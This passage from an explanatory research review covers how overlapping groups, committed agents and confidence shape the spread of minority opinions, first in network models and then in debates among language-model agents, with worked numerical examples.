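The two papers that reuse Iacopini's game, *Hyper-cores promote localization and efficient seeding in higher-order processes* (2023) and *A unified framework for identifying influential nodes in hypergraphs* (2025), choose the committed agents by their position in the network. In the original study, the lone agent's success at moderate β could also have been due to the way the students' groups overlapped. Iacopini and colleagues tested this by shuffling the groups' members while keeping the group sizes. Moderate reluctance still helped, as expected from the equations for a randomly mixed population, so the lone agent's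 success didn't depend on the students' particular pattern of shared membership.

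## How overlap between groups carries or stops a minority view

In the naming game, a single speaker can add a new name to every group member's memory, so one shared member may be enough to carry it to another group. A group that votes is much harder to persuade because a single newcomer with a different opinion is usually outvoted. How far a view spreads among voting groups therefore depends on how many members they share.

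In an invented example, a long row of five-member groups meets one after another to decide whether to launch or postpone. Each group adopts the option whose supporters have the greater total weight, and all its members then hold that opinion. At first, only A, a member of the first group, wants to postpone. Every other agent has a weight of 1, so if A's weight is above 4, the other four members of the first group switch to postponing.

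Suppose the next group shares s members with the first, not including A, and each of these converts speaks with a weight of c. They win if

s × c > 5 − s

| Shared members | Vote in the next group if converts have ordinary weight | Weight each convert needs to win | Groups it takes to cover 101 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost, 1 to 4 | Above 4 | 25 |
| 2 | Lost, 2 to 3 | Above 1.5 | 33 |
| 3 | Won, 3 to 2 | Above 0.67 | 49 |
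| 4 | Won, 4 to 1 | Above 0.25 | 97 |

If converts' opinions carry ordinary weight, the view spreads from one group to another only when the groups share at least three members. One or two shared members are outvoted and go back to favouring launch. They may then argue for launching in the first group, where A converts them again. With fewer than three shared members, A's view therefore prevails in every group A attends but does not spread to others.

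The last column of the table shows that a large overlap slows the spread of a view. With three shared members, each meeting reaches only two new people, so the view would take about twice as many meetings to reach everyone as it would with one shared member, if it could pass between groups at all.

A group also votes 3 to 2 for postponing if its three converts come from three different groups. If each group already contains one quiet sympathiser, two shared members are enough.

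### How much confidence the converts pick up

So far, converts have had the same weight as everyone else. Now suppose that A has a weight of 6 instead of the usual 1, and that each new set of converts keeps half the extra weight of those who convinced them. The converts' weights in the second to fifth groups are then 3.5, 2.25, 1.63 and 1.31. With two shared members, the view wins in the second, third and fourth groups but fails in the fifth, because 1.31 is below the required 1.5. With one shared member, it fails in the second group.

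If converts keep 80% of the extra weight, the view spreads as far as the third group with one shared member and as far as the eleventh with two. With three, it spreads along the whole row whatever fraction converts keep. Confidence can make up for a small overlap, but only for a limited distance. The rule Moussaïd and colleagues drew from their experiment suggests the distance is short, since someone who adopts another person's answer gains at most one point of confidence from the exchange.

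The threshold of three doesn't depend on voting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Weighted Median Opinion Dynamics with Higher-Order Effects*, study agents who move towards the weighted median of the opinions around them, a position with at most half of the total weight on either side. They call a set of agents cohesive if every member gives at least half of its weight to the set. Their model also includes anchors and the average opinions of whole groups. Without these, a cohesive set whose members agree never changes its opinion, much like the sets in Chowdhury and colleagues' model.

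In the row of groups, a member of the second group who isn't in the first listens to four people. With two shared members, two of those four favour launching, so the unshared members form a cohesive set and keep their opinion. With three shared members, only one of the four favours launching, and the unshared members change their opinion. When the shared members fail to persuade the others, the median rule, unlike voting, lets them keep their own opinion too, because at least half of the people they listen to agree with them. The two groups then remain split.

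People are probably less predictable than either rule implies. Some members who lose a vote privately keep their view and try again at the next meeting, which would help a small overlap carry that view. Others will say nothing when they expect to lose.

### When two agents who agree reinforce each other

Agents on a scale don't need to win a vote, because they can move part of the way. In the linear models, a group then has the same effect as separate conversations between its members. Neuhäuser and colleagues change this by making two people who agree more persuasive together. In a trio, the pull of agents j and k on agent i is

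e^(λ|x_j − x_k|) × [(x_j − x_i) + (x_k − x_i)]

The first factor depends on how far apart j and k are, and the second is the linear pull. If λ is zero, the first factor is always 1 and the model is linear. If λ is negative, j and k pull hardest when they agree and more weakly the further apart they are.

Take a trio in which A is at 1 while B and C are at 0, with λ = −1. B and C agree, so they pull A down with a strength of 2. B hears A and C disagree, which reduces the pull on B from 1 to 0.37, and the same goes for C. A therefore moves much faster than the other two. If d is the remaining gap, A moves at 2d and the others at d × e^(λd). Adding up their movements until the gap closes gives A's influence share:

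A's share = ln(3 / (2 + e^λ)) / (−λ)

This is 24% at λ = −1 and 4% at λ = −10, compared with a third in the linear model. A lone dissenter is doubly disadvantaged in this model, since the dissent also weakens the pressure towards A that B and C exert on each other.

The same thing happens in a large population where every possible trio meets. Neuhäuser and colleagues simulated 100 agents, 20 of them at 1 and 80 at 0. With λ = −1, the agents settled below the initial average of 0.2. Solving the equations for a very large population gives about 0.16. When the two sides were equal in size, the average stayed at 0.5. Reinforcement on its own therefore helps whichever side is larger.

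### When a small camp outweighs a large one

A minority can benefit from reinforcement if it is the majority in the groups that connect it to everyone else. Neuhäuser and colleagues show this with ten agents who start with opinion 0 and five who start with opinion 1. Every possible trio within each camp meets, and one more trio links two members of the smaller camp to one member of the larger. At λ = −10, the population settles closer to the minority's opinion than to the majority's.

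The two minority members in the connecting trio agree, so they pull the majority member toward their view at full strength. Each minority member hears one person from each camp, and the disagreement between those two almost cancels their pull. The majority member keeps moving toward the minority view and draws the rest of the large camp along, while the small camp barely moves.

A rough calculation shows that the outcome depends heavily on which agents are in that one trio. The calculation assumes that each camp restores its internal agreement much faster than the camps approach each other.

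| Members of the connecting trio | Linear model (λ = 0) | Mild reinforcement (λ = −1) | Extreme reinforcement (λ = −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the minority, one from the majority | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| One from the minority, two from the majority | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The numbers are final opinions, so anything above 0.5 is closer to the minority's view. In the first row, the result passes 0.5 at λ = −1.39, where two people who disagree completely have a quarter of the influence of two who agree. The minority therefore needs fairly strong reinforcement to win. λ = −10 is an extreme case, in which a pair who disagree completely have practically no effect on anyone.

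The advantage also depends on the minority's members agreeing, because otherwise they don't reinforce one another in the connecting trio. If more trios connect the groups, the minority needs two of the three seats in most of them. Neuhäuser and colleagues connected two camps of ten with 80 random trios and varied how many had two members from one camp and how many had two from the other. The final opinion moved towards the camp that held the majority in more trios. When the split was nearly even, the outcome varied a lot from run to run.

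Suppose A has persuaded B and C on the launch team. If D alone takes the view to the second meeting, three people who agree with each other will push back. If B and C instead invite E to a small planning meeting, E hears the view from two people who agree. The minority then has a local majority, although it is no larger or more confident than in the first case.

All of this assumes that people respond to agreement among others. Neuhäuser and colleagues also study agents who respond less to a group the further its average is from their own opinion, which reverses the drift. When 20% of agents are at 1 and the rest at 0, the average is 0.2, so majority members are 0.2 away from it and minority members are 0.8 away. If responsiveness falls as e^(−distance), the majority responds at 82% of full strength and the minority at 45%, so the average moves towards the minority. Stubborn agents can have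 even more influence. In a simulation with five agents on each side, the final opinion shifted towards those who resisted distant groups when their opponents were especially open to such groups.

The two kinds of nonlinearity therefore affect a minority differently. Peer pressure favours the larger side unless the connecting groups are arranged against it, whereas agents' reluctance to listen to opinions far from their own protects the smaller side almost anywhere. Asch's experiments are some evidence for peer pressure of this kind, because the pressure grew steeply as the number of opponents rose from one to three. But his students often resisted, which shows that people don't respond to pressure as uniformly as these agents do.

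### Committed agents at the centre of overlapping groups

A few committed agents are likely to be most effective where many groups overlap. *Hyper-cores promote localization and efficient seeding in higher-order processes* tests this in the group naming game of Iacopini and colleagues. The paper defines a core as the largest set of agents in which everyone belongs to at least k groups that each have at least m members in the set. To find it, one discards groups with fewer than m members, then removes agents left in fewer than k groups. Removing an agent shrinks its groups, which may then have fewer than m members, so one repeats both steps until no more agents need to be removed.

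An agent has high "hyper-coreness" if it remains in the core at high values of k for many values of m. Such an agent belongs to many sizeable groups whose other members also belong to many sizeable groups. Having many contacts is not enough, since an agent could get them from one very large group or from many private conversations.

The simulations compared this placement with random placement and with placement based on two measures that use only the network of pairs. The groups came from real records and included people who sponsored the same bill in the US Congress and people on the same email. The table gives the critical mass at one value of β, the probability that a group settles on a name when it can.

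| Placement of the committed agents | Congress bills, unanimity rule, β = 0.62 | European email, union rule, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.68% | 1.53% |
| Core of the network, counting contacts | 2.20% | 0.61% |
| Core of the network, counting shared groups | 2.04% | 0.92% |
| Highest hyper-coreness | 0.64% | 0.31% |

Good placement of the committed minority reduced the critical mass by a factor of about four in the Congress data and five in the email data. It also made the minority's success less dependent on β. In the Congress data, the minority took over in 7.9% of the tested combinations of β and committed share with random placement, and in 41.5% with the best placement.

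For the email data, the same figures were 37.0% and 56.4%, but choosing agents from the core of the contact network already gave 51.9%. A version of hyper-coreness that gave more weight to common group sizes did worse than that, at 45.2%. The paper suggests that this version undervalues very large groups, which are rare but can spread a name to many people at once.

This is some of the best evidence that real patterns of overlap can help a committed minority, since the groups did share members. But it comes from simulated agents choosing a name, and cosponsoring a bill isn't the same as discussing it as a group. Under the unanimity rule, a committed agent who belongs to many large groups can also block the old name in all of them, whereas in the row of voting groups, an agent with ordinary weight would lose in each one. A central position gives a minority more groups to influence, but what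 it can do in each depends on how that group makes decisions.

### Nested groups and partly overlapping groups

Overlap can mean nesting, where a small group is entirely inside a larger one, or partial overlap, where each group has members the other lacks, as in the two launch meetings. These two types have different effects. *Hyperedge Overlap drives Synchronizability of Systems with Higher-Order interactions* (2025) measures nesting between groups of different sizes and partial overlap between groups of the same size.

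Most studies of either kind use contagion models, in which an idea spreads like an infection. Each agent has either adopted the idea or not, and adopters sometimes drop it. Non-adopters may catch the idea but never argue against it, so they can't win adopters back as the majority does in the naming game. These models therefore show how overlap affects the spread of an idea that meets no organised opposition.

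Kim and colleagues varied the share of possible pairs inside trios that also met as pairs, in populations where each agent belonged to three trios and six pairs. An adopter could pass the idea to its partner in a pair, but in a trio the idea could reach the third member only after the other two had adopted it. The idea spread most widely, and took off at the lowest rate of transmission within pairs, when that share was about half.

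In this model, nesting pairs inside trios can help an idea spread within a trio, but it leaves fewer pairs that connect the trio to other agents. If one member of a trio adopts the idea and also meets a second member privately, the second may adopt it too, and the two can then try to persuade the third together. Each agent has on average 6 − 6ε pairs outside its own trios, where ε is the degree of nesting, so the number falls from six with no nesting to zero with full nesting.

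When Kim and colleagues raised the number of pairs per agent to 12, full nesting became best, because six of each agent's pairs still led outside its trios. This seems to explain why an earlier paper, *Disentangling the Role of Heterogeneity and Hyperedge Overlap in Explosive Contagion* (Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), found that more nesting consistently made it easier for an outbreak to start. Its networks averaged about 12 pairs and three trios per agent.

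The study also separated spread through pairs from spread through trios. When the pairs were not nested inside the trios, the trios contributed little until the pairs had produced enough adopters. With full nesting, spread through pairs and trios started at the same time. Private conversations among members of the same group therefore help a minority prepare for the group's meeting.

### Gradual and abrupt spreading

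Partial overlap affects whether an idea spreads gradually or all at once. Malizia, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperedge overlap drives explosive collective behaviors in systems with higher-order interactions*, measure overlap by how many different people an agent meets. An agent in four trios can have from four to eight distinct companions. If it has eight, none of them appears in more than one of its trios, and the overlap is 0. Six companions give an overlap of 0.5, and four give 1. In networks built from records of face-to-face contact, with an average of six trios per person, the overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.

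They then simulated contagion among 1,000 agents, starting with either 1% or 80% adopters. At an overlap of 0.1, the idea died out from a 1% start but persisted from an 80% start over a range of transmission rates. Raising transmission slightly beyond this range made adoption jump. At an overlap of 0.8, the starting share no longer mattered and adoption rose gradually with the transmission rate. *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks*, a review by Xie, He and colleagues (2026), draws the same contrast.

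When partial overlap is low, a small minority's idea can also die out under conditions that would sustain it if many people already held it. High overlap prevents this, but adopters then keep meeting the same people and have fewer new ones to convince. The row of voting groups had a similar trade-off, although there converts of ordinary weight could spread their view to the next group only if the overlap was large.

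Studies disagree about whether nesting prevents abrupt spreading. Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues conclude that it changes how an abrupt outbreak begins but does not prevent it. *Nested hyperedges promote the onset of collective transitions but suppress explosive behavior* (2026) takes the opposite position. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that both can be right. When adopters could drop the idea and later take it up again, sufficient nesting made the change gradual, but only if transmission through trios was below about 2.3 on their scale. Above that, the change was abrupt even with full nesting. Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues used a value of 15 on the same scale in their main comparison of nested and unnested networks.

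### How overlap can keep a minority view alive

When opinions compete, closeness within one part of a population can help an idea take hold there but keep it from reaching the rest. *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions* simulates agents whose opinions are positive or negative and vary in how extreme they are. Each agent's opinion drifts towards zero as the agent loses interest in the issue, while interactions in pairs and trios pull it towards the opinions of others. Agents also give more attention to groups whose opinions are close to their own, and the stronger this preference is, the less they hear from the other side.

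The simulations started with random opinions among 1,899 agents, who belonged to ten pairs and three trios on average. When the total influence was strong, the population either became extreme in one direction or split into two opposed camps. Splits became more common as the share of pairs inside trios that also met as pairs rose from none to half to all. Agents in these nested groups keep hearing the same few people, so two opposed opinions can survive next to each other.

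Adding more trios had the opposite effect. As the average number of trios rose from three to seven and then 15, splits became less common at moderate levels of preference for similar groups. More agents then belonged to at least one trio whose average opinion opposed their own. A mixed trio can be especially persuasive. Suppose an agent and one of its two companions favour launching, while the other companion strongly favours postponing. The group's average may lean towards postponing, but the agreeing companion makes the group seem closer to the agent's own view, so the agent gives the group's opinion more weight.

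Close-knit groups help a minority view such as A's survive. To convert everyone else, A's side needs members in mixed groups, where they risk changing their own minds. The paper doesn't test committed agents or give one camp more confidence than the other, so its results can't show how many committed members a minority would need to shift the overall opinion.

### When the network hides the real majority

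A local majority can matter even when people don't meet in groups. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, studied this effect in a voting game with 2,520 participants. They assigned players to two parties of equal size and showed each player the current voting intentions of only certain others. Players had reasons both to vote for their own party and to reach agreement with the whole group, so someone who thought their side was losing might switch.

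The arrangement of these contacts favoured one party even when everyone had the same amount of influence. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. For example, suppose four of nine people want to postpone and five want to launch. They are split into three groups of three. Two groups each have two postponers and one launcher, and the third has three launchers. If everyone adopts the majority view in their group, six people will favour postponing and three will favour launching, although nobody was more persuasive or confident than anyone else.

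The losing side wastes its votes by putting three people together where two would have been enough. Similarly, in the model by Neuhäuser and colleagues, the minority prevailed by having two of the three members of the connecting trio. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* connects the experiment to wider research on "majority illusions", in which many people see a majority around them that doesn't exist in the population.

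A minority survives but doesn't gain when both sides keep mostly to themselves. St. Cloud State University's *Information gerrymandering*, which reproduces a commentary on the study, describes a network of ten people who favour orange and eight who favour blue, each with four contacts. When the contacts are random, eight people correctly infer that orange is ahead, eight infer a draw and two think that blue is ahead. When people mostly know their own side, everyone thinks their own side is winning and has no reason to compromise.

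In simulated elections between two equally popular parties, one party could win up to 60% of the time, according to infoDOCKET's *How information gerrymandering influences voters* (2019). The researchers found similar structures in the US federal government and eight European legislative bodies, and estimated from their experiments that these could shift more than 10% of the vote.

A few zealots, who never change their vote, increased the bias when they were in the right places. They are the closest this experiment comes to a confident minority, and the result agrees with the simulations of committed agents in cores, where position also made a small number of firm agents more effective. But the players saw lists of individual intentions and didn't talk in overlapping groups, so the study can't show whether a member shared between groups would have kept their view when a whole group disagreed.

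### When an opinion belongs to the other side

Some group boundaries remain even when many people want to cross them. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) ran a coordination game around the 2020 US elections. Participants played in all-Republican or all-Democratic groups and earned more when they made the same choice as others. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random half of its members to favor the other option.

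The options had neutral labels in the control condition and partisan political images in the other, and the images did not affect what anyone earned. With neutral labels, groups were slow to agree at first but moved quickly to the new option after the payoffs changed. With partisan images, groups agreed quickly at first, but after the change their members kept making different choices, even though the disagreement cost them money.

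*Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, the researchers' account of their experiment, explains that they changed the incentives of 50% of members to be on the safe side. That is twice the share of confederates who overturned conventions in the experiment by Centola and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because Centola's confederates never gave in, while these participants were free to return to the old choice. Still, a group label was enough to stop a change that half of the members had good reason to want.

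The groups in this experiment shared no members, and everyone in a group belonged to the same party. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an option that seems to belong to the other side, not to a person who does. It is reasonable to expect a similar response to a shared member whom the second group sees as an outsider. In the row of five-member voting groups, three shared members who have adopted the minority view outvote the other two if each of their votes counts for more than 0.67 of a full vote. At half weight, they lose by 1.5 to 2, and the groups would have to share four members for the view to spread.

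## Confidence and influence among language model agents in debate

Models of voting groups assume how much weight a confident member's opinion carries. With language model agents, researchers can estimate that weight, because after every round the agents can report how likely they think each answer is. Bause and colleagues used such reports to find out which agents gain influence in a debate. Their agents formed a single group, and none of the experiments below had overlapping groups, so the results concern influence within a group, not how views spread between groups.

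### Measuring confidence and influence

In each debate, five agents answered a multiple-choice question alone, then discussed it for five rounds in which each agent saw all the others' responses. All five ran on the same model, either GPT-5.4 Mini or Qwen2.5 with 14 or 72 billion parameters. The debates used 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; 300 from BBQ, which tests for social bias; and 100 from CommonsenseQA. Agents were instructed to change their answer if they found the others' reasoning valid and otherwise to keep it.

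Each agent also reported a probability for every possible answer, which the other agents did not see. Bause and colleagues calculate an agent's confidence from its probabilities before the discussion:

confidence = 1 + (p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

Here d is the number of possible answers and p_1 to p_d are the probabilities the agent assigns to them. The negative of the sum is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Confidence is 0 if the agent assigns every answer the same probability and 1 if it assigns all the probability to one answer.

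| Probabilities for four answers | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.32 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 90%, 3.3%, 3.3%, 3.3% | 0.69 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 |

As the third row shows, this measure oddly rates an agent split evenly between two answers as more confident than one that is 70% sure of a single answer, because the first agent gives the other two answers no probability.

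Bause and colleagues estimate influence by fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents average the opinions they hear but stay anchored to their first opinion. The agents are not given the model's equations. For each question, a program searches for the anchors, self-weights and weights between agents that best reproduce the probabilities the agents reported. An agent's influence is the weight of its initial belief in the group's average final belief.

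The method follows *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on six models. The fitted equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs over ten rounds. In the debates that Bause and colleagues ran, the mean squared error was about 0.002, or a typical error of four or five percentage points.

A close fit is only limited evidence for the model, because the model has about five adjustable parameters for each agent. On BBQ, whose questions have three answers, an agent reports only about ten independent numbers during the discussion. In a more demanding test, Abedini and colleagues fitted the model to the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three. It still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation, although beliefs that have already settled are easy to predict.

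The model also can't represent agents who learn something new from one another. If three agents give the right answer probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60%, averaging can't take any of them above 60%. But *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes a debate among three agents in a ring, each hearing only one other, in which belief in the right answer rose above every agent's starting value. One agent's argument may give another a reason it hadn't thought of, which an influence share doesn't capture.

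### Which agents gain influence

Agents that started out more confident generally gained more influence. An agent's confidence relative to the others mattered most. Bause and colleagues measure this by dividing the agent's confidence by that of the second most confident agent. An agent with a confidence of 0.69 has a ratio of 2.2 if the next agent is at 0.32, but only 1 if the next agent is equally confident. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an anchor's influence likewise depends on its strength relative to other anchors.

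Bause and colleagues then trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict influence from the agents' confidence, their initial agreement with the group, their belief in the right answer and similar variables. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in influence (R² = 0.7). A second random forest, which predicted whether an agent would become the most influential one, was right 90% of the time. Because only one agent in five can be the most influential, always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time, so the second forest made about half as many errors as that baseline.

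Confident agents were less likely to give up their answer when they disagreed with the group, and in the fitted model the other agents tended to give them more weight. But agents running on the smaller Qwen model were less confident than the others and still less likely to change their answer to the majority's.

The most stubborn agents also had the most influence, partly because the formula calculates influence from the anchors. The link with initial confidence is more informative because Bause and colleagues measured confidence before the agents heard one another.

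The groups usually reached consensus, and a small number of agents accounted for most of the influence. The model predicts both results if one or two agents have weak anchors and the rest have almost none. But influence calculated this way describes the opinion the group would reach after unlimited discussion. A lone anchored agent eventually has 100% of the influence. However, if its anchor is 0.01 and it belongs to a group of five that weighs all opinions equally, its initial opinion would make up only about 21% of the group's average opinion after five rounds. Some of the apparent dominance may therefore not have occurred in the actual debates.

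Very weak anchors also make the calculation unstable. Bause and colleagues excluded 4% of the fitted debates from the influence analysis because of this kind of instability. If nobody was noticeably stubborn in those debates, excluding them makes influence look slightly more concentrated than it was.

### When it helps to follow the confident agent

Giving confident members more influence helps a group only if those members tend to be right. Bause and colleagues compare the debate to a "mixture of experts", a machine-learning design in which a router selects which of several models to rely on for each input. In the debate, the agents do this themselves, without a trained router, when some give way and others don't.

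They score beliefs by the Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others). When agents' beliefs differ, the average belief always has a lower loss than the mean of the agents' losses. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that gives the right answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.02, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.5. The mean of the two losses is 0.26, but the average belief, 70%, has a loss of 0.18. The difference of 0.08 measures the diversity of the two agents' beliefs.

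A debate beats the best single agent if

specialisation gain + remaining diversity > cost of trusting the wrong agent

- The specialisation gain is how much the loss would fall if the group always followed whichever agent was best on that question, instead of the agent that was best overall.
- The remaining diversity is the benefit of averaging that survives once some agents have more influence than others.
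- The cost of trusting the wrong agent is how much worse the influential agents are, on average, than the best agent for each question.

In one example, five agents answer questions with four possible answers, and each agent is competent on a different fifth of the questions. The competent agent assigns 90% probability to the correct answer, while the other four know nothing and assign 25% to each answer. If the correct answer gets probability q and the three wrong answers split the rest evenly, the loss is 4/3 × (1 − q)².

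| Whose belief the group adopts | Probability of the truth | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The competent agent's | 90% | 0.013 |
| The equal average of all five | 38% | 0.513 |
| An uninformed agent's | 25% | 0.750 |

If the group follows a single agent and picks the wrong one in a fraction δ of cases, its expected loss is 0.013 × (1 − δ) + 0.750 × δ. This is below 0.513 when δ is less than about 68%. A random choice would be wrong 80% of the time, so the group only has to choose somewhat better than chance.

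The threshold depends on the Brier loss, though. Averaging the agents' probabilities equally gives the correct answer 38% and each wrong answer about 21%, so a group that picks its most likely answer is always right. A group that follows the wrong agent half the time would be right in only 62.5% of cases, even if uninformed agents guess correctly a quarter of the time. In this example, following the confident agent gives the group better-justified confidence, but it can't do better than averaging if only the final answer counts.

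### When confident agents are wrong

The 68% figure also depends on uninformed agents being hesitant. Suppose one of the four uninformed agents assigns 90% probability to a wrong answer and divides the rest equally among the other answers. Following this agent now produces a loss of 1.75 instead of 0.75, while the loss of the equal average rises only to 0.61. Following one of the two confident agents then beats averaging only if the group picks the wrong one less than about 34% of the time.

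Both agents have a confidence of 0.69, so confidence can't help the group identify the competent one. Choosing between them at random gives an average loss of 0.88, well above the loss from simple averaging. If the mistaken agent were slightly more confident than the competent one, a group that followed the more confident agent would be wrong every time.

But confidence can also help a lone agent prevail when it is right. Suppose that four agents each assign 50% probability to the same wrong answer, 20% to the correct answer and 15% to each of the other two, while the fifth assigns 90% to the correct answer. Averaging these probabilities equally gives the wrong answer 41% and the correct one 34%, so the group gets the question wrong. It would be right if it followed its most confident member. Bause and colleagues show one of their debates in which the most confident agent was right and persuaded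 most of the others to change their answers.

In practice, the benefit depended on the questions. The table compares the accuracy of the debates with that of a simple average of the agents' initial beliefs, across the 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of instructions.

| Question set | Average gain in accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.1 points | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| BBQ | 0.8 points | −1.0 to 2.4 |
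| CommonsenseQA | 0.1 points | −1.4 to 2.6 |

Bause and colleagues also compared the debates with a version of the model that used the same weights for every question. On MMLU-Pro, the debates did better in 11 of 12 combinations, which suggests that the agents shifted influence towards those who knew more about each question. On CommonsenseQA, the debates did better in only one. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes evidence that the benefits of debate are unstable and often come more from combining answers than from exchanging arguments.

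Competition can make confidence even less informative. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue assigned sides in 60 policy debates and privately bet on their chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average bet rose from 73% to 83%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher, although only one could win. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their bets still rose to 57%.

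These bets concern winning an argument, not the truth of an answer. Human debaters are also overconfident. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. But the humans' estimates varied much more than the models', and that variation matters for influence. If every agent is about equally sure, relative confidence gives listeners little basis for choosing whom to believe.

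### Showing agents one another's confidence

Agents in an ordinary debate have to infer each other's confidence from the wording of messages. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, added a confidence score from 0 to 100 to every answer. Either the model stated the score itself, or a program calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 for two rounds, after an initial round in which the agents answered independently. Lin and Hooi prompted the agents to pay special attention to the scores.

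Since a score of 90 can correspond to different accuracy in different models, Lin and Hooi also calibrated the scores. Platt scaling worked best. It uses a separate set of questions to fit a curve that maps a model's raw scores to how often the model is right. For example, if a model is right only 70% of the time when it gives a score of 95, the other agent receives a score of 70. The table shows accuracy with self-stated scores calibrated this way.

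| Partner of GPT-4o mini | Question set | Better model alone | Debate without scores | Debate with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BIGGSM (long calculations) | 62.8% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama | MMLU (academic subjects) | 82.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama | MATH (competition problems) | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Phi | BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
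| Phi | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| Phi | MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Phi | MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

Confidence scores improved the results of every debate by three to five points. The gain over the better model alone was sometimes much smaller, and on BIGGSM, Phi would have done better without a partner. Scores helped partly without persuasion, because when the two agents still disagreed at the end, debates with scores used the more confident agent's answer, while those without scores chose at random. But the agents' own final answers also improved, with Llama's accuracy on MMLU rising from 76.7% to 83.1%, so the exchange itself must have worked better.

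Poorly calibrated confidence scores could remove the benefit of including scores in debate. In the MMLU debates with Phi, uncalibrated scores based on word probabilities gave an accuracy of 80.1%, slightly below the debate without scores. When the agents initially disagreed and exactly one was right, that agent had the higher score in 61% of cases. After a round of debate, the correct agent had the higher score in only 27% of the remaining cases. When the scores were calibrated with Platt scaling, the figures were 67% and 58%.

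The drop to 27% is probably due in part to which disagreements lasted. If an agent that is right and confident usually persuades its partner quickly, the remaining disagreements are those in which the wrong agent is more confident. This makes confidence a particularly poor way to settle a long dispute.

Calibration can also backfire. Histogram binning, which groups similar confidence scores and replaces each with that group's success rate, reduced accuracy on BIGGSM with Phi to 67.5%, from 69.3% without scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, it pushed GPT-4o mini's scores so low that Phi's were higher on average even when GPT-4o mini was right. Calibration isn't always necessary either, since raw self-stated scores sometimes did as well as calibrated ones.

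### Training agents to use confidence

Agents that see each other's confidence scores may not use them well. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state their own confidence accurately and to respond sensibly to the confidence of others.

They start from a result by Choi and colleagues about debates between identical agents that give every answer equal weight. In that model, each time an agent hears an answer, it adds one to its count for that answer. If agents give the right answer with 60% probability, on average 60% of the new counts support it, so the expected belief in it stays at 60%. Debate can raise or lower a particular group's belief in the right answer, but it doesn't help on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

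Weighting the counts by confidence changes this. Suppose half the answers are right, and average confidence is 8 out of 10 for right answers and 5 for wrong ones. Right answers then make up about 62% of the total weight (8/13), so belief in the truth tends to grow with every round. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds in general if more confident answers are more likely to be right. If the confidence levels were reversed, right answers would get only 38% of the weight and the debate would drift towards the wrong answer.

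Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a reward. Agents earned reward for answering correctly, and for expressing high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong. Each model was then tested in debates among five copies of itself, which ran for five rounds and ended with a majority vote.

Ordinary debate did worse than a majority vote without discussion in 11 of 16 comparisons (two models on eight sets of questions, some of which overlapped). Debate with trained confidence beat the vote in 15 of 16, usually by one or two points. The largest gains, of five and six points, were for Llama on two sets of science questions from outside the training data, so the training also helped on unfamiliar tasks.

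Some of this improvement could come from rewarding the agents for right answers. To check, Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to pick the best answer from a debate without using confidence. For both versions, the researchers chose a varied set of starting answers from ten candidates. The agents trained on confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. This small difference is a better measure of what confidence adds.

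For Qwen, selecting varied starting answers raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct agent from 79% to 91%. But a lone correct agent still has to persuade four others, and calibrated confidence gives them a reason to put more weight on its answer.

### Whether a surer opponent persuades more

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first and gave its confidence level. The other then checked the answer for flaws. If they disagreed, each could reply once more, and either could change its answer.

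Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. When the models disagreed, debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong, and a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident.

Yet the models were generally about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Their stated confidence never fell below 60%, perhaps partly because the prompt told the first speaker to be self-confident. Vamosi and Forkert found 577 cases in which the debate corrected a first speaker who was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer. Skipping the debate whenever the first speaker was confident would have lowered accuracy by 5.7%.

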